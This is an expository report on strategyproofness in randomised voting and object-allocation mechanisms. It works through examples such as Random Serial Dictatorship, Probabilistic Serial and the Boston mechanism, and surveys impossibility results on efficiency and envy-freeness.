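# Approximate Strategyproofness in Randomised Voting and Allocation, and Its Trade-off with Efficiency and Fairness

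## Random voting and allocation mechanisms, and what strategyproofness asks of them

A random ordinal mechanism is a rule that takes every participant's ranking of the options and returns a lottery that settles the group's decision. Some of these rules elect a single winner. Others allocate things that nobody can split or sell, such as seats at public schools, dormitory rooms or subsidised flats. The subject belongs to social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and to mechanism design, the part of game theory that deals with designing such rules.

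Much of the theory concerns strategyproof mechanisms, in which no participant can ever do better by submitting a false ranking. This requirement is strict and often rules out the mechanisms that are best on efficiency or fairness. Approximate strategyproofness allows small gains from lying, and researchers study how much this lets a designer improve efficiency or fairness.

When people misreport their rankings, a mechanism will have trouble finding an outcome that is good by their true preferences, as Mennle and Seuken point out in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms* (2015). Their *Partial Strategyproofness* (2014) argues that participants in a strategyproof mechanism don't need to guess what others want or how they will play, so the designer can robustly predict what they will report.

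### Agents, rankings and lotteries

The participants, called agents, each rank a set of alternatives. The list of all their rankings is a preference profile. A mechanism assigns to every possible profile a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the alternatives that add up to one. In voting, the usual assumption is that rankings contain no ties.

Allocation, in which each agent gets its own object, is a special case of voting, as Aziz, Brandt and Brill (2013) explain in *The Computational Complexity of Random Serial Dictatorship*. The alternatives are the complete assignments of objects to agents, and each agent is indifferent between many of them because it cares only about the object it gets itself. For example, there are six ways to give three agents one object each from a, b and c. An agent who likes a best, then b, then c ranks these six assignments in three tied pairs: the two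 that give it a, then the two that give it b, then the two that give it c.

The number of assignments grows quickly (ten agents and ten objects allow 3,628,800), so researchers normally work with a table of probabilities, with one row per agent and one column per object. Each row adds up to one, and no column adds up to more than the number of copies of its object. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that every such table has a lottery over complete assignments that produces exactly its probabilities. Each agent cares only about its own row, which is its lottery over objects.

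### What "no gain for any utility function" means

Whether an agent gains by lying depends on how the agent compares lotteries. The standard assumption is that each agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each alternative, and prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Agents report only their rankings to the mechanism, and many utility functions fit the same ranking.

Suppose an agent ranks a over b over c, with utility 1 for a, 0 for c, and u for b, where u can be anything between 0 and 1. If the agent can choose between b for certain and a lottery that gives each alternative with probability one third, b is worth u and the lottery is worth (1 + u)/3. The agent therefore prefers the lottery if u is below one half and b if u is above it, but submits the same ranking in both cases.

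Some comparisons do come out the same way for every utility function, and stochastic dominance picks them out. One lottery stochastically dominates another, for a given ranking, if for every k it gives at least as much probability to the agent's top k choices. With three alternatives there are only two things to check, the chance of getting a and the chance of getting a or b. The reason this is the right test shows up once one rearranges the formula for expected utility:

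expected utility = u(c) + [u(a) − u(b)] × (chance of a) + [u(b) − u(c)] × (chance of a or b)

Both square brackets are positive whenever the utilities fit the ranking, so a lottery that is at least as good on both chances has at least as high an expected utility for all such utilities. If a lottery is worse on one of the chances, the agent will prefer the other lottery under some utilities that fit the ranking, namely those that make the bracket next to that chance large and the other bracket tiny. In the example above, the even draw has the better chance of a (one third against zero) and the worse chance of a or b (two thirds against one). Neither lottery dominates, which is why the answer depended on u.

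A mechanism is strategyproof if telling the truth gives every agent at least as much expected utility as any lie, whatever rankings the other agents report and whatever utility function fits the agent's true ranking. Equivalently, the lottery an agent gets from the truth must stochastically dominate every lottery it could get by lying. Some papers call this SD-strategyproofness or strong strategyproofness.

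Definitions of strategyproofness differ in how they treat incomparable lotteries. In *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, Brandt and Lederer (2024) trace the stronger definition to Allan Gibbard's 1977 work. Under that definition, a lie that leads to an incomparable lottery counts as a successful manipulation, because it helps some agent with that ranking. Weak strategyproofness, which is much easier to satisfy, counts a lie only if it leads to a lottery the agent prefers under every utility function that fits its ranking. In this report, "strategyproof" without a qualifier means the stronger definition.

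### Four ways to pick a winner

One profile of three voters can distinguish four voting mechanisms. Voters 1 and 2 rank b over a over c, and voter 3 ranks c over a over b.

Random Dictatorship picks a voter at random and elects that voter's first choice. Random Duple picks two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them, with a coin toss to break a tie. Uniform Plurality elects the alternative that the most voters rank first, and Uniform Veto elects the one that the fewest voters rank last. Both break ties uniformly at random.

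| Mechanism | Chance of a | Chance of b | Chance of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Dictatorship | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Random Duple | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Uniform Plurality | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform Veto | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Random Duple gives this result because b beats a and c by two votes to one, and a beats c by the same margin. Of the four mechanisms, only Uniform Veto selects a with certainty, the compromise that nobody ranks last.

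Random Dictatorship and Random Duple are strategyproof. Random Dictatorship draws one voter at random and selects the alternative that voter ranked first, so no voter gains by ranking a different alternative first. Random Duple draws two alternatives at random and holds a majority vote between them. A voter's ranking matters only through how it orders those two, and voting for the worse one never helps.

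Uniform Plurality is not strategyproof. Suppose the three voters rank a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b. Each alternative has one first place, so each wins with probability one third. If voter 1 moves b to the top, b has two first places and wins for certain. These are the two lotteries compared above, so voter 1 gains from the lie if their utility for b is above one half and loses if it is below.

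Uniform Veto fails even weak strategyproofness. Suppose all three voters rank c last, and voter 1 ranks a over b over c. Neither a nor b has a veto, so each wins with probability one half. If voter 1 falsely ranks b last, a is the only alternative without a veto and wins outright. Voter 1 prefers this outcome under any utility function that fits their true ranking.

### Five ways to hand out objects

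A profile from Mennle and Seuken's paper on partial strategyproofness helps illustrate the allocation mechanisms. It has three objects, a, b and c, with one copy each. Agent 1 ranks a over b over c, agent 2 ranks b over a over c, and agent 3 ranks b over c over a.

Random Serial Dictatorship (RSD) puts the agents in a random order and lets each in turn take its favourite among the objects that are left. Agent 1 gets a in five of the six possible orders. In the other, 3, 2, 1, agent 3 takes b, agent 2 takes its second choice, a, and agent 1 is left with c. Seen as voting over complete assignments, RSD is Random Dictatorship adapted to ties: the first agent narrows the set of assignments to its favourites, and each later agent narrows what remains until one assignment is left. RSD is strategyproof because an agent's ranking has no effect on what is left when its turn comes. RSD is easy to run,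 but Aziz and colleagues proved that computing its exact probabilities is #P-complete, which computer scientists take as strong evidence that no fast method exists for large cases.

Probabilistic Serial (PS), which Anna Bogomolnaia and Hervé Moulin proposed in 2001, treats each object as one unit of probability that agents eat over time. All agents eat at the same speed for one unit of time, each from its favourite remaining object. Here agent 1 starts on a while agents 2 and 3 share b. When b runs out at time 1/2, agent 2 joins agent 1 at a, and agent 3 moves to c. Object a runs out at time 3/4, and all three eat c until time 1. Agent 1 ends up with a 3/4 chance of a and a 1/4 chance of c.

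PS is not strategyproof. If agent 1 claims to like b best, all three agents start on b, and agent 1 ends up with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for a, b and c. Its chance of getting a falls from 3/4 to 1/2, but its chance of getting a or b rises from 3/4 to 5/6. With a worth 1 and c worth 0, agent 1 gains by lying if b is worth more than 3/4. PS is still weakly strategyproof, meaning that no lie leads to a lottery that dominates the truthful one.

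The Boston mechanism takes its name from school choice. In the naive version, every agent draws a random number and applies to its first choice. If an object has too many applicants, those with higher numbers get it. The remaining agents apply to their second choice in round two, their third in round three, and so on, even if that object is already gone. In the adaptive version, they instead apply to the best object still available. On the three-agent profile, both versions give a to agent 1, while agents 2 and 3 have a one-half chance each of getting b, and the loser gets c.

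Adding a fourth agent and a fourth object, d, shows how the two versions differ. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d, and agents 3 and 4 rank b, c, d, a. Round one gives away a and b. In the naive version, the loser from the first pair then applies to b, which is already taken, while the loser from the second pair applies to c and gets it. Agent 1 therefore gets a or d with equal probability. If agent 1 instead lists c second, it competes for c in round two and turns half of its chance of d into a chance of c, which is better under every utility function. In the adaptive version, both losers apply to c in round two anyway, so agent 1 gets the improved lottery without lying. Skipping removes this manipulation but does not make the adaptive version strategyproof. Mennle and Seuken list Minneapolis, Seattle, San Diego and the German city of Freiburg among the places that have used some variant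 of these mechanisms to assign school seats.

Rank-value mechanisms, which come from the economist Clayton Featherstone, award points according to how each agent ranks the object it gets, with a lower choice never earning more than a higher one. They choose the assignment with the most points in total, subject to every agent getting one object and no object being assigned more often than it has copies. On the three-agent profile, any points scale that values a first choice above a second and a second above a third gives a to agent 1, b to agent 2 and c to agent 3. Agent 2 gets b instead of agent 3 because c is agent 2's last choice but agent 3's second.

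The scale usually matters. Mennle and Seuken (2013), in *Hybrid Mechanisms*, give an example in which agent 1 ranks a over b over c and the other two agents rank c over a over b. If first, second and third choices earn 10, 6 and 0 points, the highest total is 22, and it requires giving agent 1 its second choice, b. With 10, 4 and 0 points, the highest total is 20, and agent 1 gets a. Under the first scale, agent 1 can get a for certain by claiming that b is its last choice. Teach for America, which places teachers in American schools, has used a mechanism of this family.

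The table shows each agent's chances of getting a, b and c on the three-agent profile when all report truthfully, and the expected number of agents who get their first, second and third choices under each mechanism.

| Mechanism | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | First, second, third choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSD | 5/6, 0, 1/6 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 11/6, 2/3, 1/2 |
| PS | 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 7/4, 3/4, 1/2 |
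| Boston (both versions) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Rank-value | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |

### Three standards of efficiency

Ex-post efficiency is the weakest of the three. It requires that, after the draw, no reassignment could make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. A random assignment meets this standard if some lottery over efficient assignments produces it. RSD meets it because every picking order leads to an efficient assignment. In voting, ex-post efficiency requires that an alternative has no chance of winning if another is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. Random Duple fails this test because, when all voters rank a over b over c, it elects b whenever it draws b and c.

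Ordinal efficiency applies to the lotteries agents hold before the draw. A random assignment is ordinally efficient if no other random assignment gives every agent a lottery that stochastically dominates their current one, strictly so for at least one agent. *A characterization of strategy-proof probabilistic assignment rules* (2025) calls this property SD-Pareto efficiency.

RSD can fall short of it, as an example with four agents shows. Let agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d, and let agents 3 and 4 rank b, a, c, d. Under RSD the first two agents in the order always take a and b. If those two are agents 1 and 2, one of them gets b, and if they are agents 3 and 4, one of them gets a. Each agent therefore has a chance of 5/12 of its favourite, 1/12 of its second choice, and 1/4 each of c and d. Everyone would be better off if agents 1 and 2 traded their small chances of b for the others' small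 chances of a. Each agent would then have a chance of 1/2 of its favourite, with c and d as before, which is what PS produces. RSD is still ex-post efficient, because there is nothing left to trade after the draw. *A Comment on the Averseness of Random Serial Dictatorship to Stochastic Dominance* (2016) is about this weakness of RSD.

PS is ordinally efficient at every profile of reports, but it does not always improve on RSD. In the table above, agent 1 does better under RSD and agent 2 does better under PS, so neither assignment dominates the other.

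Rank efficiency is the strictest of the efficiency standards. One assignment rank-dominates another if, for every k, the expected number of agents who receive one of their top k choices is at least as high, and it does so strictly if that number is higher for some k. An assignment is rank efficient if no other assignment strictly rank-dominates it. On the three-agent profile, PS hands out 7/4 first choices and 5/2 first or second choices in expectation, against 2 and 3 for the rank-value mechanism, so the PS assignment, though ordinally efficient, is not rank efficient. Because the standard adds up ranks across agents, it can favour a change that hurts someone. In the move from PS to the rank-value assignment, agent 3 loses its half chance of b. Whether a designer should accept that loss is a value judgement.

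### Standards of fairness

Anonymity means that agents' names do not matter. If two agents swap their rankings, the lottery stays the same in voting, and the two agents swap lotteries in allocation. Neutrality means that renaming the alternatives changes only the names in the result. Anonymity implies equal treatment of equals, which requires only that two agents who submit the same ranking get the same lottery.

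These standards explain much of the appeal of lotteries. If two people both most want the same room, a deterministic rule has to favour one of them. Serial dictatorship, in which people pick in a fixed order, is strategyproof and efficient, but the same person always picks last. Randomising the order removes this unfairness. *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* (2023) describes a general method that applies any deterministic rule to every assignment of agents to its roles, then draws one of the results with equal probability. Applied to serial dictatorship, this method gives random serial dictatorship (RSD), which combines equal treatment of equals with ex-post efficiency and strategyproofness.

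Envy-freeness is stricter. It requires that no agent prefer another agent's lottery to its own under any utilities consistent with its ranking, which means that each agent's lottery stochastically dominates everyone else's by that agent's ranking. PS satisfies this, but RSD violates it in the three-agent profile. Agent 2 gets its favourite, b, with probability 1/2 and its second choice, a, with probability 1/6, while agent 1 gets a with probability 5/6. If agent 2 values a more than 3/4 as much as b, and c at zero, it prefers agent 1's lottery.

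*An Application of Fixed-point Theory to Probabilistic Social Choice* (2014) uses a narrower definition, in which an agent envies another only if the other's lottery stochastically dominates its own. By this definition, agent 2 has no envy under RSD, because the two lotteries are incomparable. Agent 3 does envy agent 2 under the rank-value mechanism, because agent 3 gets c for certain, agent 2 gets b for certain, and agent 3 prefers b to c.

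## Can a strategyproof mechanism already meet the goal?

A designer should first check whether some strategyproof mechanism already meets the goal, since then there is no trade-off to make. For most of the goals described so far, no strategyproof mechanism does. How far the best one falls short varies a lot, and in some cases researchers know the exact gap.

### What lotteries add in voting

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved a negative result for voting rules without lotteries. If there are at least three alternatives and voters can submit any strict ranking, a strategyproof rule must either be a dictatorship, which always elects one fixed voter's favourite, or have some alternative that can never win. The result does not extend to two alternatives, where majority voting is strategyproof.

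Gibbard proved in 1977 that a random rule on strict rankings is strategyproof exactly when it is a probability mixture of unilaterals and duples. A unilateral is a strategyproof rule whose lottery depends on only one voter's ranking, and a duple is a strategyproof rule that only ever elects one of two fixed alternatives. These mixtures are strategyproof because a voter's expected utility under a mixture is the weighted average of their expected utilities under its components, so a lie that doesn't help under any component doesn't help under the mixture. Proving that no other rules are strategyproof is harder. Random Dictatorship is a mixture of unilaterals, one for each voter, and Random Duple is a mixture of duples, one for each pair of alternatives.

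Gibbard also gave a local test, which Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2023) restate in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*. Suppose a voter ranks x directly above y and then swaps them. Under a strategyproof rule, the chance of every alternative other than x and y stays the same, and y's chance doesn't fall. The swap changes only one of the voter's top-k sets, the one that contains x but not y. Truth-telling has to be best under both rankings, so each unchanged set must have the same chance under both, and subtracting one set's chance from the next shows that no third alternative's chance has moved. Gibbard showed that a rule that passes this test for every swap is strategyproof. The same test applies in allocation to an agent's own lottery over objects, and most of the arguments there rely on it.

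### Why unanimity leaves only random dictatorships

A rule is unanimous if an alternative that all voters rank first wins for certain. This seems a weak requirement, but with at least three alternatives, the only strategyproof rules that meet it draw a voter with fixed probabilities and elect that voter's favourite. Any strategyproof rule is a mixture of unilaterals and duples. If the rule is also unanimous, every component must elect z for certain when all voters rank z first. A duple on x and y never elects a third alternative z, so the mixture can't contain it. A unilateral that depends on voter i ignores the other voters' reports, so it must elect z whenever voter i ranks z first. Since this holds for every alternative z, the unilateral is a dictatorship of voter i.

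Ex-post efficiency implies unanimity, so it leads to the same result. If the designer also wants anonymity, every voter must have the same chance of being chosen as dictator, which leaves only uniform Random Dictatorship, as Lederer (2025) notes in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*.

Random Dictatorship is fair, but it relies heavily on chance. If 99 of 100 voters rank the same alternative first and the other voter's favourite is everyone else's last choice, that favourite still wins with probability 1/100. Jean-Pierre Benoît showed in 2002 that no strategyproof rule always elects an alternative that all voters but one rank first. Random Dictatorship also never elects a compromise that everyone ranks second.

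### The whole menu for symmetric voting rules

Giving up unanimity allows more strategyproof rules, but the anonymous and neutral ones still have a simple description. Mennle and Seuken give a symmetric version of Gibbard's decomposition, which states that a strategyproof rule is anonymous and neutral exactly when it is a mixture of two anonymous and neutral parts, one made of unilaterals and the other of duples. This holds because averaging a symmetric rule over all ways of renaming the voters and the alternatives leaves the rule unchanged, while making its unilateral part and its duple part each symmetric.

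Salvador Barberà described the two parts in 1979. The unilateral part draws a voter at random and elects that voter's first choice with probability p1, second choice with probability p2 and so on, where a lower choice never has a higher probability. The duple part draws a pair of alternatives at random and elects one of them, with a probability that depends only on how many voters prefer it to the other and never falls as that number grows. With three voters and three alternatives, a designer chooses at most five numbers: two for the unilateral part, two for the duple part and the weight between them.

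In the three-voter profile used earlier to compare voting rules, two voters rank b over a over c and the third ranks c over a over b. Uniform Veto elects a, which nobody ranks last, but any anonymous, neutral and strategyproof rule elects a with probability at most one half. The unilateral part elects a with probability p2, which is at most one half. The duple part elects a with probability at most (0 + 1/2 + 1)/3, which is also one half, because a cannot win when the pair is b and c, wins at most half the time against b, which two voters prefer to it, and wins at most always against c.

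### How close strategyproof rules come to other voting goals

Positional scoring rules award points by rank. Plurality gives one point for each first place. With m alternatives, Borda gives m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second and so on. In 2010 Ariel Procaccia asked what share of the best possible score a strategyproof random rule can guarantee. Mennle and Seuken report that, by Procaccia's bounds, strategyproof rules can't approximate most of these scores well in large elections.

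With many alternatives, Random Dictatorship can fall far short of the best possible Plurality score. Suppose one alternative has a share p of the first places and the others split the rest evenly. Random Dictatorship elects each alternative with probability equal to its share, so the winner's expected share is p² + (1 − p)²/(m − 1), while the best possible is p. The ratio is smallest at p = 1/√m, where it equals 2/(√m + 1). With four alternatives, that is two thirds. With 100 alternatives, when one has 10% of the first places, the winner's expected share is about 1.8%. The ratio looks better for Borda scores but means less, because the average alternative always has half of the maximum conceivable Borda score, so drawing a winner uniformly at random already guarantees half in expectation.

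Another common goal is to elect the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other in a majority comparison, whenever there is one. Exact strategyproofness rules this out, which Brandt and colleagues prove for three voters and three alternatives using only two profiles.

In one profile, voter 1 ranks a > b > c, voter 2 ranks b > c > a and voter 3 ranks c > a > b. The majority preferences form a cycle. Some alternative must have a positive chance of winning, and by symmetry we can assume it is a. If voter 1's true ranking is instead a > c > b, then c beats both other alternatives and must win with certainty. But if voter 1 claims to rank b above c, the cycle returns and a again has a positive chance of winning. Voter 1 gains from this lie if they care almost only about a.

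Brandt and colleagues prove that, with at least three voters and m ≥ 3 alternatives, the highest probability a strategyproof rule can guarantee to the Condorcet winner is 2/m. An example with four alternatives shows where this bound comes from. Suppose three voters rank the alternatives a, x, b, c; b, x, c, a; and c, x, a, b. Alternative x is second in every ranking and beats each of the others by two votes to one. The unilateral part of a symmetric strategyproof rule elects x with probability p2, the probability it gives to a voter's second choice, which is at most one half. The duple part can elect x only when it draws one of the three pairs, out of six, that contain x, so its probability of electing x is also at most one half. Dropping anonymity or neutrality doesn't help, because averaging a rule over all renamings of voters and alternatives produces a symmetric rule with at least the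 same guarantee.

Random Duple reaches the bound because a Condorcet winner wins all m − 1 pairs it appears in. No other anonymous, neutral and strategyproof rule does. The paper calls it the randomised Copeland rule, because it elects alternatives in proportion to the number of majority comparisons they win. With ten alternatives, it elects a Condorcet winner with a probability of only 20%.

This guarantee also reduces efficiency. An alternative is dominated if all voters prefer some other alternative to it. With m ≥ 4 alternatives and at least five voters, a strategyproof rule that guarantees the Condorcet winner probability α must, at some profile, give a dominated alternative probability at least α(m − 2)/(m − 1). With four alternatives, Random Duple guarantees the Condorcet winner 1/2 and gives a dominated alternative up to 1/3. Random Dictatorship guarantees the Condorcet winner 0 and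 always gives dominated alternatives 0. A fair coin toss between the two rules guarantees the Condorcet winner 1/4 and gives a dominated alternative up to 1/6. Among anonymous rules, only mixtures of these two attain this bound.

Allowing a little inefficiency barely widens a designer's choice of strategyproof rules. Brandt and colleagues show that if a strategyproof rule never gives a dominated alternative a probability above (1 − ε)/m, where m is the number of alternatives, it must be a mixture that puts weight at least ε on a random dictatorship. With five alternatives and a limit of 2% on any dominated one, that weight is at least 90%.

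### When voters may report ties

These results assume strict rankings. When voters may be indifferent between alternatives, the conflict extends even to weak strategyproofness, which forbids only lies that help under every utility function consistent with the ranking. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows this for rules that agree with Random Dictatorship whenever every voter has a single favourite.

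In 2018 Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Manuel Eberl and Christian Geist proved without that restriction that, with at least four voters and four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule is both weakly strategyproof and efficient when lotteries are compared by stochastic dominance. This form of efficiency is the voting counterpart of ordinal efficiency. They wrote the requirements as constraints on the lotteries at a set of profiles, used a solver to show that no lotteries meet all of them, and verified the argument with a proof checker.

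This overturned *An Application of Fixed-point Theory to Probabilistic Social Choice*, which claimed in 2014 that such a rule exists. The 2014 argument needed a continuous map that repairs a manipulable rule by moving its lottery towards the favourite of one voter who gains from lying. But the map isn't continuous, because a slight change in the rule can abruptly change which voter that is.

The impossibility depends on ties, because Random Dictatorship meets all the conditions when rankings are strict. In allocation, when agents rank objects strictly, the only ties are between assignments that give an agent the same object. With only these ties, PS can be both ordinally efficient and weakly strategyproof.

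### Why ordinal efficiency is out of reach in allocation

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that with four or more agents, no allocation mechanism is fully strategyproof, ordinally efficient and fair in the sense of equal treatment of equals. The conflict appears at the four-agent profile introduced earlier, where agents 1 and 2 rank a, b, c, d and agents 3 and 4 rank b, a, c, d.

In that example, RSD gives each agent a 1/12 chance of its second choice, and PS makes all four better off by replacing that with a higher chance of their favourite.

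A chain of seven profiles shows that no strategyproof mechanism can remove the 1/12, even if the only other requirements are ex-post efficiency and equal treatment. The chain uses the swap rule and one consequence of ex-post efficiency. If one agent prefers c to a and all the others prefer a to c, that agent never ends up with a, because it and whoever got c would both gain by trading. The same holds for any other pair of objects. The table follows each agent's chance of getting c.

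| Profile | Rankings of agents 1 to 4 | Chances of c | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | bacd, bacd, bacd, bacd | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | Equal treatment. |
| P2 | bacd, bacd, bacd, bcad | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | Agent 4 swaps a and c in P1. It keeps 1/4 of b and 1/4 of d and never gets a, so the other half is c. |
| P3 | abcd, bacd, bacd, bacd | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | Agent 1 swaps a and b in P1 and keeps its 1/4 of c. |
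| P4 | abcd, bacd, bacd, bcad | 1/6, 5/24, 5/24, 5/12 | Agent 1 swaps a and b in P2 and keeps its 1/6. Agent 4 swaps a and c in P3, where it had 1/3 of b and 1/4 of d, so the rest is c. Agents 2 and 3 share what remains. |
| P5 | abcd, abcd, abcd, bcad | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | Starting from four copies of abcd, agent 4 swaps a and b, which takes its chance of a to zero. Swapping a and c then changes nothing. |
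| P6 | abcd, abcd, bacd, bcad | 5/24, 5/24, 1/4, 1/3 | Agent 2 swaps a and b in P4 and keeps its 5/24, and agent 1 has the same ranking. Agent 3 swaps a and b in P5 and keeps its 1/4. |
| P7 | abcd, abcd, bacd, bacd | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | Starting from abcd, abcd, abcd, bacd, where everyone has 1/4, agent 3 swaps a and b and keeps its share. Agent 4 has the same ranking, and agents 1 and 2 share the rest. |

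P7, the four-agent profile, is P6 with a and c swapped in agent 4's ranking. Strategyproofness requires agent 4's chances of a and c to have the same sum in both profiles. That sum is 1/3, because in P6 agent 4 has a 1/3 chance of c and no chance of a. In P7 it has a 1/4 chance of c, so it has a 1/12 chance of a, the same as under RSD. By the same reasoning, agents 1 and 2 each have a 1/12 chance of b. Ordinal efficiency would require the two sides to trade these chances away, but strategyproofness doesn't allow it.

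The result extends to any larger number of agents, because we can add agents who each rank their own new object first while everyone else ranks it last. With three agents there is no conflict, because RSD is then ordinally efficient.

Restricting the rankings that agents may have doesn't help much. Suppose the objects lie on a line, like apartments that differ only in size, and each agent likes objects less the further they are from its favourite on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. *Probabilistic assignment of indivisible objects when agents have single-peaked preferences* (Chang and Chun, 2016) shows that the three properties remain incompatible under these preferences, even if all agents share the same favourite.

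### Whether RSD is the only candidate

The seven-profile chain shows that only RSD's probabilities are possible at the four-agent profile. If the same were true at every profile, RSD would be the only mechanism that is strategyproof, ex-post efficient and treats equals equally. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that it is the only one for three agents and three objects, and for years many researchers conjectured that this holds in general.

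These three properties do not always single out RSD. *On (constrained) efficiency of strategy-proof random assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2025) constructs other mechanisms with the same properties for every case with at least five agents and five objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026) settle the remaining sizes in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, assuming that every agent prefers any object to none. RSD is the only mechanism with the three properties when there are at most three agents, whatever the number of objects, and when there are exactly four agents and four objects. In every other case, other mechanisms have them too.

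Researchers first settled the case of four agents and four objects by computer, because the size of the problem had prevented a proof by hand. *Towards a Characterization of Random Serial Dictatorship* turns a slightly stronger version of the conjecture into a question about a matrix with one column for every combination of profile, agent and object, which makes about 5.3 million columns for four agents and 622 billion for five. Its authors once reported a computer proof that RSD is unique for up to five agents, but withdrew it over doubts about the program.

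The alternatives exist because the swap rule sometimes leaves room to change the probabilities. At some profiles, RSD satisfies an inequality strictly, or one agent's swap doesn't constrain what certain other agents receive. Ben Zaquen and Holzman use this room to shift some probabilities slightly on a small family of profiles, then average over the agents' names to restore equal treatment. Adding anonymity, neutrality and several other conditions from the literature doesn't restore uniqueness in large cases.

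So far, the practical loss for a designer is small, because the new mechanisms show that RSD is not the only one of its kind, but not that a better one exists. Basteck and Ehlers show that no strategyproof mechanism satisfying bounded invariance dominates RSD. Bounded invariance means that reordering the objects an agent likes less than x doesn't affect who gets x. Nobody has ruled out in general that a strategyproof mechanism violating this condition could dominate RSD.

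Stronger incentive conditions do single out RSD. Basteck's *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) replaces strategyproofness with probabilistic monotonicity, which requires that a complete assignment never becomes less likely when every agent's object in it moves up, or stays level, in that agent's ranking. RSD is the only mechanism that satisfies this condition along with ex-post efficiency and equal treatment. Marek Pycia and Peter Troyan (*Econometrica*, September 2026) reach the same result using obvious strategyproofness, under which even the worst result of telling the truth is at least as good as the best result of a lie. Basteck points out that RSD is obviously strategyproof only when agents take turns picking. If they submit rankings in advance and a computer picks for them, as in Amsterdam's secondary school admissions, RSD is still strategyproof but not obviously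 so.

### Stricter efficiency goals

Rank efficiency implies ordinal efficiency, so by Bogomolnaia and Moulin's theorem, no strategyproof mechanism that treats equals equally can be rank efficient. Clayton Featherstone proved the stronger result that no rank efficient mechanism is even weakly strategyproof, as Mennle and Seuken report.

An example with three agents and three objects shows why. Suppose agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, and agents 2 and 3 both rank them b, a, c. A rank efficient mechanism must give a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 or agent 3. At least one of these two has a positive chance of getting b. Assume it is agent 3, since the argument for agent 2 is the same. Now suppose agent 3's true ranking is b, c, a. The only rank efficient assignment then gives agent 3 its second choice, c, for certain. If agent 3 instead reports b, a, c, it gets b with some probability and c otherwise.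 Agent 3 prefers this under every utility function consistent with its true ranking, so the mechanism isn't weakly strategyproof. The argument doesn't assume equal treatment, so it also applies to mechanisms that favour some agents over others.

A random assignment is ex-ante efficient if no other gives every agent at least as much expected utility and at least one agent more. Rankings alone don't provide enough information to guarantee this. Suppose three agents all rank a, b, c, with a worth 1 and c worth 0 to each, while b is worth 0.9 to agent 1 and 0.1 to the others. Any mechanism that uses only rankings and treats equals equally gives everyone a one-third chance of each object, which is worth about 0.63 to agent 1 and 0.37 to the others. If agent 1 took b for certain and the others tossed a coin for a and c, these values would rise to 0.9 and 0.5. Lin Zhou proved in 1990 that even when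 agents report their utilities, no strategyproof mechanism that treats equals equally is ex-ante efficient.

### Envy-freeness

Equal treatment protects only agents who submit identical rankings, which may be rare. Envy-freeness protects all agents, but Alexander Nesterov showed in 2017 that it is incompatible with strategyproofness and ex-post efficiency. For three agents, this follows from the uniqueness result, because envy-freeness implies equal treatment and so RSD would be the only candidate. RSD is not envy-free at the three-agent profile used earlier, where agent 2 can envy agent 1. *Fairness and Efficiency* (2014), the working paper behind Nesterov's article, also shows that RSD remains unique for three agents if equal treatment is weakened to require only that no agent strictly envies another with the same ranking.

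*Strategy-Proof and Envy-Free Random Assignment* (Basteck and Ehlers, 2021) weakens the efficiency requirement further, applying it only to profiles where every agent has a different favourite, so everyone could have their favourite. Even then, no strategyproof and envy-free mechanism for three or more agents always gives every agent its favourite. If the mechanism must also never leave an agent without an object while one acceptable to that agent is left over, the most it can guarantee each agent at these profiles is a 2/n chance of its favourite, where n is the number of agents.

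The mechanism that reaches this bound lets one randomly drawn agent take its favourite object and assigns the rest uniformly at random. If all n agents have different favourites, each is drawn with probability 1/n. An agent who isn't drawn gets its favourite with probability 1/(n − 1), which adds another 1/n to its overall chance. With 30 students who all want different rooms, each gets the room they want with probability 1/15, whereas RSD would give all of them the room they want. Leaving some objects unused helps a little. For three agents, the guarantee rises from 2/3 to 5/6 if each agent receives no object with probability 1/6, and no strategyproof, envy-free mechanism can guarantee more than 17/18.

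A designer who wants to stay exactly strategyproof is therefore probably better off keeping RSD and accepting some envy. *Random Serial Dictatorship is √2-Envy-Free* (2026) shows that no agent values another's lottery at more than √2 (about 1.41) times its own. At the three-agent profile, agent 2's envy factor is at most 1.25.

### Waste when agents can refuse objects

In many applications, people would rather have nothing than some of the objects on offer. A family may prefer a private school to the public schools it likes least, for example. RSD can then waste objects. Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, study this with an example of four agents and three objects, a, b and c. Agent 1 accepts only a and c, preferring a. Agent 2 accepts only b and c, preferring b. Agents 3 and 4 accept only a and b, preferring b.

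Object c goes unused in the 4 of 24 orders where agents 1 and 2 pick before the other two. In 4 other orders, agent 1 gets nothing. For example, in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, agents 4, 3 and 2 take b, a and c. The assignment is efficient in every order. Before the order is drawn, however, there is a 1/6 chance that c goes unused and a 1/6 chance that agent 1, who would accept c, gets nothing. A random assignment could raise agent 1's chance of getting c by 1/6 without changing anyone else's chances.

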